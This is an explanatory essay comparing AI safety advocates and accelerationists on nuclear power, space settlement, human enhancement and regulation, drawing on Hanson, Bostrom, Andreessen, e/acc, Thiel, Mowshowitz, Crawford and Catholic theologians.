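| Nuclear power | No | No | No | No | Only if it makes bombs easier to build |

No single test applies only to AI. Concerns about scope, limiting the stake, learning from failure and defence apply to pathogens and nanotechnology as well. The test about agents excludes those two but includes augmented people and settlers. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that augmented people start out with human motives, so AI differs from the rest because it might be a powerful agent that is not human.

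People who don't believe that a superintelligence would have its own goals should therefore view it much like engineered pathogens. They could still want strict controls, but they would have little reason to call AI unique. Nuclear power raises hardly any of the concerns, so it is consistent to fear AI and want more reactors, even without the argument about agents. Space settlement is harder to classify, because whether it raises these concerns depends on guesses about wars that nobody has fought.

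### Whether people simply fear the future

Hanson thinks that all these reasons mostly disguise a fear of change. He argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people are vaguely optimistic about the future but become deeply uncomfortable when somebody describes it in plausible detail. They usually avoid this discomfort by dismissing the description as science fiction, which chatbots have made harder to do. He gives two earlier examples of the public vividly picturing a future and rejecting it: nuclear energy about 50 years ago and, more recently, human genetic engineering.

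Hanson also argues that people's descendants would have had alien values even without AI. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy have, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. People alive today might then share the world with more powerful descendants who reject much of what people today care about. He thinks the feared superintelligence differs from these descendants mainly in that it is made of metal, arrives implausibly fast and, as a single dominant system, would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans.

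Hanson's explanation predicts that people who fear AI will also oppose nuclear power and human genetic engineering. It fails for Yudkowsky and Soares, who support nuclear power and want to use genetic engineering. A reader raised a similar objection under Hanson's post, saying that he, his friends and intellectuals they follow, such as Yudkowsky, welcome new technologies in general. These examples don't show whether the prediction holds for the wider public, whose fears Hanson was also describing. It is easier to test for the public, using surveys.

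Hanson's claim about values doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. In a September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that the book's argument proves "way too much". In his paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares say that we can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it evolved or was trained, so a powerful AI will probably want strange things and kill us to get them. Hanson replied that evolution and culture also shape human descendants, so the same reasoning would imply that they will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He answered the objection that AI will change faster by saying that culture changes fast too. He also saw no reason to measure speed by the clock rather than by how quickly the creatures involved experience events.

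Part of the reply is that some changes are not random. A reader of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* compared values to the design of an engine, which may still work after careful changes by people who understand engines but will be ruined by random ones. Human parents have usually tried to pass on some of what they value, and children begin with much the same kind of brain. Hanson's comparison would be close if AI developers could pass on values as reliably, but whether they can depends on whether the alignment problem can be solved.

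In the discussion of the review, Falk Lieder also questioned how unpredictable training is. He argued that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and something new that triggered the detector was bound to appeal. If so, developers could predict many similar failures in AI and prevent them. Erich Grunewald replied that this explanation works for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. He thought Lieder's account might show that failures were likely without showing which ones.

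Even if Hanson is right that distant descendants may be as alien as AI, that could be a reason to worry about both. He also gives little weight to the fact that earlier generations usually died of old age as later ones replaced them, whereas people who fear AI catastrophe expect it to kill everyone at once. Hanson answers that peaceful retirement is far from assured in a future where culture changes very rapidly. This is a fair warning about that future, but it hardly reduces the danger from AI.

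### Inventions nobody has thought of yet

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* challenges the exception for AI by extending the worry to technologies that do not exist yet. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks this is luck, and that people cannot uninvent a technology.

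He asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb could be made with only glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, a world of eight billion would have about 8,000 such people, and most cities would soon be destroyed.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably resolve conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers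 the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and AI could create any of them. The examples in the last column are illustrations and not his.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | How AI might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | A freely available system helps anyone to make a plague |
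| Powerful states gain from using destructive force | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Rival states race to superintelligence despite the danger |
| Many small, profitable actions add up to disaster | Much worse global warming | Companies each hand a little more control to AI |
| People coordinate well but misjudge the risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Everyone agrees that a system is safe, and it is not |

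The race between states also resembles a variation he gives on Teller's worry. Suppose careful calculations had shown a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take another ten years. The Manhattan Project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Here everyone can see the danger and still have a reason to accept it.

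Bostrom thinks that improving people's motives would do little about the easily made weapon. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut that risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster. It could take one person, hundreds or even millions, depending on how destructive the weapon is. If the number is equally likely to fall in any of three tenfold ranges, halving the group lowers the chance of disaster by log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3, or about 10 percentage points. With six ranges, the reduction is about 5 points.

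A ban on AI alone would leave the world exposed to any other black ball. But Bostrom does not recommend stopping technology in general. That would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and an existential catastrophe in itself. Giving up a few particularly dangerous lines of research may still be sensible. For a general solution, he looks to much stronger global governance and policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that software monitors for signs of an attack. He acknowledges that this could have very serious drawbacks, but deliberately says almost nothing about them.

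People who accept the hypothesis therefore have a reason to fear technology in general, but not to oppose all of it. They can still put AI first, because it is a danger they can identify now and might speed up the discovery of others. They may find it harder to combine fear of AI with libertarian politics, since some of the remedies involve far more surveillance than a limit on the largest computing projects would.

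### What delay costs people alive now

Yudkowsky and Soares object that building superintelligence gambles with everyone's life. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will die anyway. About 170,000 people die each day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The patient is in danger without the operation and may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

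The 97% threshold described earlier assumes a very large gain in lifespan. The argument can also work with a smaller gain, but the acceptable risk falls quickly. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people now have left on average, life expectancy would rise as long as the risk was below one-third.

Those figures assume a choice between launching now and never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting may be better, and the following calculation uses a simplified version of his model. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which the risk falls, measured continuously. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as the remaining risk exceeds

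34 / (35 + 1,400*r*)

The 1,400 is the life expectancy after a successful launch, and the 35 is that figure divided by 40. The table shows the best delay for different starting risks.

| Starting risk of annihilation | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None | 3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
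| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 5 years |

The percentages are reductions in the remaining risk, not percentage points. Very slow progress can favour launching at once, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying, and a short delay is best when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and for many settings he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

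The bottom row applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. People who think annihilation is nearly certain and expect safety research to be slow should want to wait decades, even if they care only about people alive today. Bostrom's argument is stronger against safety advocates who put the risk at 10% or 20%. On his model, they need another reason to support a long delay. The most common is concern for future generations, which is also why his *Astronomical Waste* favoured patience.

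Haggstrom rejects the exercise, and in *Full speed ahead* he classes the paper as AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In response to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that he was examining one moral view that might be part of a more complex one, and that he would not endorse it all things considered. The surgery comparison is also incomplete. Unlike a surgical patient, the eight billion people who would share the risk of an AI launch have not been asked for their consent, and the young have more to lose from a failed launch than the old. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and warns that selfish people should be willing to take even greater risks.

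Delaying AI does less harm if other research can provide the same benefits. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* asks whether building AGI is the best way to cure disease, lengthen life or reach the stars, or whether it would be better to work on those goals directly. Bostrom assumes little progress without superintelligence when he uses a figure of 40 remaining years of life. If ordinary medicine began to slow ageing, people could be more patient about AI.

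### Whether governments can restrict AI alone

Treating AI differently is practical only if a government can hold back one technology while others advance. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that governments have often done so. From the late 1970s, American regulators tightened the rules on nuclear power until new plants became uneconomical. This seems to have slowed reactor research around the world and probably slowed American economic growth, but other industries kept innovating. AI Impacts also gives the examples of geoengineering research, which opposition has largely prevented, and genetic modification of humans, which one researcher in China attempted before his arrest.

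In the essay, AI Impacts responds to people who think that a lasting ban on AI would need a worldwide police state. They fear that research would move to countries with weaker rules, and that better algorithms would eventually let somebody build AGI on a home computer. AI Impacts argues that innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, capital and suppliers, which seldom move abroad intact when regulators shut them down. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large computing projects are easy to track. Algorithms would also improve more slowly once money and talent had moved to other fields.

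This evidence supports a 50-year pause better than a permanent ban, as the essay accepts. It also has weaknesses as a guide to AI. AI researchers can work remotely, and anyone can copy finished software in moments. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them, so a signature alone would not show that a rival had stopped. Ord still thinks the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence once the danger was clear, but such a late agreement would have to hold when the temptation to break it was greatest.

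The precedents are also awkward for the safety advocates who would most like to rely on them. The essay's clearest examples of successful restriction include nuclear power and human challenge trials, both of which Yudkowsky and Soares champion. These examples show that regulators can stop one field while the rest of the economy grows, but Yudkowsky and Soares think regulators should have encouraged these fields. A public frightened enough to restrict AI may also be willing to restrict embryo editing, even if the people who first called for restricting AI want the opposite.

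## Do accelerationists and safety advocates disagree about anything besides AI?

Accelerationists worry that if the public learns to fear AI, it will want limits on other technologies too. Many of the best-known safety advocates don't want those limits either, and would welcome more nuclear power, faster medical research and, eventually, settlements in space. So part of the dispute is about whether society can restrict AI without also restricting other technologies. But the two camps also disagree about who should have to prove that a technology is safe and how much power international bodies should have. Some accelerationists also deny that anything important would be lost if machines replaced people.

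### The accelerationist case

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. Technology needs intelligence and energy, and he looks to AI for more intelligence and nuclear power for more energy. He expects that as both become cheaper, everything else will too, until Earth can support 50 billion people or more and some of them settle other planets. On this view, slowing AI would hold back every other technology.

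Andreessen also treats opposition to these technologies as a single campaign. He writes that for six decades it has demoralised society under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He is especially hostile to the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. He says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, and that it would have prevented nearly all progress since humans first used fire. But listing these ideas together doesn't show that the same people believe them. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares constantly talk about existential risk but champion nuclear power.

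The e/acc movement is slightly older than the manifesto. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, its founders try to derive a political programme from physics. They start with a theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this well, and intelligence helps them find more energy. The founders regard capitalism as a larger intelligence that directs resources to whatever civilisation finds useful. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

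One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body to feed younger living things. Even if physics favours civilisations that use more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help them.

The founders' argument against regulation is more specific. They cite a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which in its simplest form is

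rise in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose half of a population have 1.1 offspring each, the other half have 0.9, and the offspring inherit their parents' fertility. Average fertility is 1 and the variance is 0.01, so the next generation averages 1.01. If the halves have 1.5 and 0.5 offspring instead, the variance is 0.25 and the next generation averages 1.25. The more varied population improves 25 times as fast. The founders infer that heavy regulation slows progress by making companies and technologies more alike.

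The theorem works because unfit individuals die out without harming the rest. Markets often work this way too, since a firm with a bad product goes bankrupt while its competitors carry on. But a firm that lost control of a superintelligence might destroy everyone, including its competitors. This is a good argument for letting people experiment with most technologies, but it fails for any experiment that could wipe out the whole population, including one with an engineered plague.

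### Thiel and world government

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, complains that technology has slowed down. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that ships, trains, cars and planes kept getting faster from 1750 to 1970, ending with Concorde and the Apollo missions (quoted in the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless*, 2025). He thinks progress has since slowed in most fields except computing, partly because people had "very legitimate worries" that it would lead to nuclear or environmental disaster. The Nation (2025) reports that he also blames hippies for converting Western countries to an ideology of peace and safety. In a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, he complained that "technology" now usually means computers.

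Thiel is therefore less excited about AI than most accelerationists. He told Douthat that AI is "the only thing we have", and that he would also like trips to Mars and cures for dementia. He guessed that AI is about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. He estimated that the internet added perhaps one percentage point a year to economic growth for 10 to 15 years, which would make an economy roughly 10% to 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but he expects far less from it, good or bad, than Yudkowsky does (see also his December interview in The Spectator, *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’*, 2025).

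In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. In a leaked recording of the first lecture, quoted by SpaceDaily, he said that today's Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. This is the clearest statement of the theory that fear of AI is a form of hostility to technology. But it is wrong about Yudkowsky, who supports nuclear power and human enhancement.

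Thiel has a better argument about institutions. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account, quotes him as saying that people's default solution to every existential risk is "one-world governance". He has also complained that American drug and nuclear regulators in effect set the rules for the whole world because other countries defer to them. He and Sam Wolfe developed the argument in the Catholic-leaning journal *First Things* in July 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, they argue that climate activists and AI safety researchers mean no harm but are helping to build treaties and regulatory bodies that a future tyrant could take over.

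This worry applies even if safety advocates support other technologies, such as nuclear power, because a body strong enough to halt AI everywhere might later be used for something else. The seriousness of the danger depends on what the body does. Inspecting a few dozen very large data centres requires much less authority than the universal surveillance Bostrom imagined. Safety advocates who dislike state surveillance have reason to share Thiel's concern and to prefer the narrowest treaty that would work.

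Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's own companies. That is a reason for suspicion, but a self-serving argument can still be right. His more serious objection is that if regulators are unknowingly working for the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed. It becomes hard even to ask how a treaty limited to superintelligence would differ from a world government.

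### One dial or two

In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI might kill everyone, proposed a kinder explanation of the accelerationists' behaviour. Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen had both published arguments against fear of AI that he found bizarrely poor for such intelligent people. He guessed that they thought public debate could not handle exceptions, so society had only a single "Dial of Progress" that controlled how freely people could build anything, from houses and power plants to AI. On this view, anyone who warns about AI also helps to block housing and energy, and the sensible response is to cheer for progress without qualification.

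His best evidence was an exchange about Covid in March 2020. Robin Hanson had suggested allowing small groups to infect themselves deliberately and then isolate, which he thought would reduce the total harm. Cowen answered that in practice this would let the disease spread unchecked, because governments could send only very crude messages. He judged Hanson's carefully limited freedom by its effect on the general level of caution.

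Mowshowitz thought the theory was partly true. If there were only one dial, he would turn it as high as it would go, even though this might get everyone killed, because he thought a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions, including about AI. But he would much prefer a separate dial for AI. With everything else turned up, people would feel less need to rely on AI for growth and would be more willing to be careful with it. He offered accelerationists a trade: safety advocates would campaign for housing, energy, medicine and the everyday uses of AI, and accelerationists would concentrate on those subjects and stop dismissing the risk of extinction.

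Commenters raised several objections to the theory that there is only one dial. One pointed out that governments had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology in general, so there must be several dials. The same commenter added that a species able to manage only one dial should probably turn it down, because it could not be trusted with ever more powerful inventions. Others thought the theory might be self-fulfilling, since there is only one dial if everybody acts as though there is. Another complained that the theory gave people an excuse to push the public towards a future they would hate if they understood it. Another argued that each country has its own dial, so any country that slowed its AI development would fall behind its rivals.

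Even if regulators can slow one field without slowing the rest, a campaign against one technology may still harm others. Andreessen believes that the ideas which stopped fission will be used against fusion. That could happen even while computing advanced freely.

If Mowshowitz is right, public statements are a poor guide to what either camp believes. Accelerationists might play down the danger from AI to protect nuclear power. Safety advocates might praise nuclear power to show that they are not Luddites, which is close to what Mowshowitz asked them to do. There is less reason to doubt positions that draw criticism, such as support for genetic enhancement, which has brought safety advocates accusations of eugenics.

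### Crawford's middle position

Jason Crawford belongs to progress studies, a loose movement of writers who study how material progress happens and want more of it. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he agrees with accelerationists that concern for safety has become an obsession. He thinks it has stunted nuclear power, delayed lifesaving treatments, stopped useful clinical trials and made it harder to have children. He says opponents of new technology have always used safety as an argument against it. In 1820s Britain, a critic of the railways thought 18 miles an hour was far too fast and wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine.

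But Crawford also regards safety as one of the achievements of progress. Early cars had no seat belts, and many X-ray technicians lost their hands because the machines had no shielding. Engineers solved such problems after people had been hurt. As life became safer, people reasonably began to demand that new products be tested before use. Crawford wants AI to be tested before use too, even if it never acquires goals of its own, because an ordinary software bug could cause a disaster in a system that ran power plants or financial markets.

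He also makes the political argument that people are already worried about AI, so if the friends of progress offer no solution, somebody else's will be adopted. He fears a new agency that would demand proof of safety before approving any AI system, because he thinks that approach stopped nuclear power for decades. He prefers the American government's treatment of self-driving cars, which companies have tested and introduced gradually.

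Crawford wants safety work so that AI can advance, and he rejects slowing progress as a goal. His position is attractive if engineers can find the dangers in AI while they are still small, as they did with cars. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that engineers would survive their first serious mistake with AI. Anyone who shares that doubt will want to know what happens if the system is ready before the safety work is finished. Crawford and the safety advocates therefore agree that safety engineering is valuable but disagree about whether it can keep up with AI.

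He thinks the public ignored AI risk for years because people doubted that AI would work, and that they needed almost no persuading once a working chatbot appeared, because they already believed that technology can be dangerous. If he is right, people who are wary of technology in general may have joined the AI debate only recently, long after the technology enthusiasts who began it.

### What both camps support

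The table compares what prominent people in each camp have written about the same subjects.

| Subject | Accelerationists | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Andreessen wants to build the 1,000 American plants that Richard Nixon proposed in 1973 | Yudkowsky and Soares champion it |
| Space settlement | Andreessen expects people to settle other planets | AI Impacts has published enthusiasm for it from an opponent of AGI |
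| Human intelligence | Andreessen wants to expand it, mainly through work with intelligent machines | Yudkowsky and Soares want to augment people biologically |
| Medicine | Andreessen expects AI to find many cures | Yudkowsky and Soares support human challenge trials |
| Everyday AI | Andreessen wants it everywhere | Mowshowitz favours it |
| Superintelligence | Andreessen opposes any slowing of AI | Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt |

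Some accelerationists want to speed up a longer list of technologies. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by an e/acc supporter, says that the movement is mostly about AI for now but is really about biotechnology, nanotechnology, brain technology, mind uploading and space. It identifies these as the subjects extropians used to discuss on their mailing lists. Yudkowsky was discussing them at the time too. But safety advocates, some of whom fear nanotechnology or simulated brains, would not want to speed up all of these technologies.

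The two camps have also shared donors. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, an introduction to another of Thiel's interviews, says he was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. He also paid for research on ageing and for seasteading, the founding of new communities at sea. He later gave the institute's best-known researcher as an example of the sort of person the Antichrist would be.

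His donations show that enthusiasm for radical technology once drew money to both AI safety and life extension. They don't show that he ever wanted AI slowed, since Yudkowsky had at first hoped to build a superintelligence himself. Musk's investments in rockets, brain implants and DeepMind are also hard to interpret. People invest out of hope, fear or an expectation of profit, so an investment is better evidence that someone takes a technology seriously than that they want it developed faster.

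### Precaution and the burden of proof

Outside AI, the most general disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. Andreessen wants to abolish the precautionary principle, while Yudkowsky and Soares want the strictest precaution only where a failure could kill everyone.

A simple calculation shows why somebody might want different rules for different technologies. Suppose a technology has probability *p* of causing a disaster that costs *L*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. Allowing it is better than forbidding it when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or equivalently when

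*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If a disaster would be ten times as large as a technology's benefit, people should allow the technology as long as the chance of disaster is below about 9%. If the disaster would be 10,000 times as large, the chance must be below 0.01%. Engineers can often show that a machine meets the first standard, but nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence meets the second. A person who accepts this calculation can therefore sensibly ask the developers of a superintelligence to prove that it is safe, while asking the critics of a new reactor to prove that it is dangerous.

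An accelerationist could accept the formula and still object to how governments would use it. Regulators get blamed for accidents they allowed but rarely for cures they delayed, so they may apply the strict standard to everything. Crawford and Andreessen both cite nuclear power as an example. Safety advocates who accept that account of nuclear regulation need to explain why an AI regulator would behave better, or why a bad one would still be worth having. Those who think extinction likely can easily answer that an overcautious regulator of superintelligence would do far less harm than a careless one.

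Outside AI, the difference over precaution should matter most in dangerous biology. Mowshowitz would restrain chemical weapons and experiments that make germs more dangerous, but he wants nearly everything else to go faster. Andreessen's manifesto mentions pandemics only as a problem that vaccines have solved and that AI can help with. He believes more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. The e/acc founders want freedom to experiment in every part of civilisation, a principle that, taken literally, would protect the germ experiments too.

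It would be unfair to assume that accelerationists oppose restrictions on engineered pathogens. A manifesto is unlikely to list exceptions, and few people on any side defend making plagues deadlier. But if accelerationists do accept such restrictions, they agree that some research is too dangerous to leave to the market. They then disagree with safety advocates about whether this is also true of AI, which depends on facts about AI rather than on a principle about progress.

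### Whether machines replacing humans would be a loss

Accelerationists disagree among themselves about machines that might replace humanity. Andreessen writes, "All the machines work for us," and says that humans will always be the masters of technology. The e/acc founders write that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they value intelligence whether it runs on brain cells or computer chips. Some of them call themselves post-humanists. They argue that intelligence must move to other materials to reach the stars, and they want to speed up the change. Andreessen nonetheless lists Beff Jezos, an e/acc founder, first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

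Safety advocates could agree with Andreessen that machines should serve people, but they doubt that a superintelligence would do so automatically. His confidence that humans will stay in charge assumes what they dispute. Their disagreement with the e/acc founders is also about values. Even if both sides knew that humanity would die out and brilliant machines would spread through the galaxy, the founders might call that progress, while Yudkowsky would call it the worst disaster in history.

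They argue that if earlier species had been able to prevent their descendants from becoming different, humans would never have evolved. They also dismiss the fear that the machines would be "zombies", intelligent but with no inner experience, because they expect conscious minds to be more capable and therefore to win the competition.

The argument from evolution proves little about what living people should want. Humans may be glad that their ancestors gave way to them and still have no duty to give way to machines. The argument about zombies depends on consciousness giving minds a competitive advantage, which the founders assert without evidence. A company buys an AI system for the work it does, and would probably pay as much if the system felt nothing.

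On this question, an enthusiastic transhumanist may side with religious bioconservatives against e/acc. Bostrom counted the possible lives of simulated people among those that humanity would lose by going extinct. Many transhumanists hope to leave their own biology behind, but they want to preserve people, or at least some of what people care about. The e/acc founders look for value in intelligence as such and regard attachment to the human form as a prejudice, which they compare to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

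### AI as the way to everything else

The safety advocates' position could be inconsistent if one accelerationist argument is right. If AI is the quickest route to fusion, longer lives and settlements in space, then slowing AI delays them too. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that slowing it will cause deaths. He considers letting people die because an AI was never built a form of murder.

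The lives lost by delaying AI matter, but they can be compared with the risk. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AI could have saved half of them. A year's delay would then lead to 31 million deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's eight billion people. If safety researchers used the year to lower the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused. This calculation counts an old person's death the same as a child's, ignores future generations, and assumes that AI would cure half of what kills people. But it shows that Andreessen's accusation depends on his belief that the danger is close to zero. If the danger is 10% or 20%, the people who refuse to slow down are taking the greater risk with other people's lives.

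Safety advocates can also reply that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Andreessen's own examples of preventable deaths are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. An AI can drive a car safely without being able to run a company or design its successor. Even Yudkowsky would exempt AI built purely for biology from his proposed ban.

Narrow AI is only a partial answer. A general system trained on all of science may find treatments that a specialised one would miss, and accelerationists can fairly say that nobody knows how much would be lost without it. The boundary between narrow and general AI is also hard to write into law, because companies can combine narrow systems or gradually broaden them. And a model that is very good at designing proteins might also be very good at designing toxins, so safety advocates who fear engineered pathogens would want limits on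 some narrow systems as well.

Thiel doubts that more intelligence would help as much as either side expects. He told Douthat that the world has had plenty of smart people and that progress has been stuck for other reasons, perhaps because society doesn't tolerate people with unorthodox ideas. A conventionally clever AI would not change that. If he is right, Andreessen is too hopeful about AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares are too hopeful about enhanced humans. Slowing AI would also hold back other technologies less than most accelerationists fear.

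### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In September 2026, some leaders of AI companies moved closer to the safety advocates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed his call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reservations.

Musk's endorsement is further evidence that a person can want slower progress in AI and faster progress in nearly everything else, since he is still interested in Mars and brain implants. However, he had feared AI for more than a decade and was never a typical accelerationist. None of the three executives who backed the idea adopted Yudkowsky and Soares's position. They wanted to keep building more capable systems at a more careful pace, and an agreed pace may suit companies that are already ahead.

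Thiel had meanwhile moved the other way. Lichtenberg reports that by July Thiel had extended his argument to Pope Leo XIV, claiming that the pope's openness to regulating AI made him another unwitting helper of the Antichrist. Zuckerberg's reluctance did not settle the matter inside Meta, where Alexandr Wang later gave his warning about self-improving AI.

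## Who fears AI and opposes the other technologies too?

Some opponents of AI distrust a wide range of new technology, although Thiel was wrong to describe Yudkowsky as someone who wants to stop all science. They include religious and populist conservatives, who see AI and human enhancement as parts of a single attempt to replace human beings. Some secular critics think much the same, but trace the attempt to eugenics rather than to a rebellion against God. These opponents object most to technologies that would alter people or make them unnecessary, and few of them oppose technology as such.

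### Joe Allen and the merger with machines

Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, hosts the political show *War Room*, which has a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen. According to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, Allen has a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied how cognitive science and human evolution relate to religion. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book.

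Allen, in *Dark Aeon*, calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He thinks the merger has already begun, because billions of people use smartphones, and expects it to continue until people wire their brains to AI systems. In a conversation that Blaze Media reported, he defined transhumanism more broadly, as the quest to go beyond the human through science and technology. That definition covers chatbots, brain implants and edited embryos. Allen opposes these technologies together because he thinks they serve the same purpose, whereas Joy feared several technologies together because they could all produce things that copy themselves.

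His reasons are religious. He believes that people are answerable to realms beyond this one, and he expects many of them to treat AI systems as "digital deities". But he suspects that the god-like AI that companies promise is largely a "sales pitch". So if a survey asked how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, he might give a low probability, even though he is among the fiercest opponents of building it.

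Allen was talking to the podcast host Nicole Shanahan, who was alarmed by companies that she said were already making human eggs without ovaries. She thought it was impossible to stop this work or the work on brain chips. Benson-Tilsen hopes for the same egg-making technique but thinks it is not yet ready.

Another Christian writer, Jacob Leonard Rosenberg, welcomes Yudkowsky as an ally on AI but rejects his transhumanism. In All Israel News' *Prominent transhumanist on Artificial General Intelligence*, he favorably contrasts Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt with the "reckless rush to create digital gods", but objects that Yudkowsky would like to become something similar himself. As an evangelical, Rosenberg believes that God will transfigure human nature and that people should not try to escape it. He also believes that no technology can prevent the end of history that God has decreed,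 so he fears extinction less than Yudkowsky does. He objects mainly to the pride of the people building AI.

### What Catholic theologians object to

The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, makes the fullest religious argument in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which it published with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The Commission distinguishes transhumanists, who want to perfect human beings, from posthumanists, who deny that there is a human form worth preserving. Bostrom roughly fits the first group and the e/acc founders the second. The Commission considers transhumanists naive and arrogant, and accuses posthumanists of trying to escape from being human.

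The theologians do not object to people wanting to surpass themselves. They think this desire is part of human nature, and they borrow a word from Dante, *transumanar*, for its proper fulfilment, in which God raises people beyond themselves. Their complaint is that transhumanists look to technology for something that people can only receive as a gift. They give several more specific objections to enhancement:

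- It begins from resentment of the human condition, and especially of the body, which enhancers treat as an obstacle instead of as part of who a person is.
- It makes people's acceptance depend on their becoming more perfect, so that those who stay as they are may come to seem superfluous.
- It could divide humanity into an enhanced class and a primitive one, and nobody has explained who would decide which people belong to which.
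- It turns having children into planning genetically perfect offspring, and leaves out the love between parents and the support that families give.

A secular reader could accept most of this list, though the belief that life is a gift is harder to share without believing that someone gave it. Bostrom also takes the worry about inequality seriously.

The Commission welcomes early diagnosis and better treatment, and does not reject every improvement. It asks how far people may go while still aiming at the good of the human being. It defines enhancement as raising abilities beyond the normal or average. That line is hard to apply, because a vaccine can raise a healthy person's resistance to a disease well above what is normal for someone who has never caught it, yet hardly anyone thinks vaccines damage human dignity. The objections above apply much better to parents who design their children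 than to patients who want to stay well.

The theologians' fear of AI also differs from Yudkowsky's. They think AGI is still far off, but that its effects could escape human control if people let their own intelligence weaken and then ask AI to manage the problems it has caused. In their account, people can lose control by giving it away, even if the AI has no goals of its own. The theologians also object to the ideal of knowledge without a body or moral sense, and they discuss AI and enhancement together because they find the same ideal behind transhumanism. This objection gives them no particular reason to oppose nuclear power or spaceflight, and they quote Pope Francis admiring the beauty of aircraft and skyscrapers.

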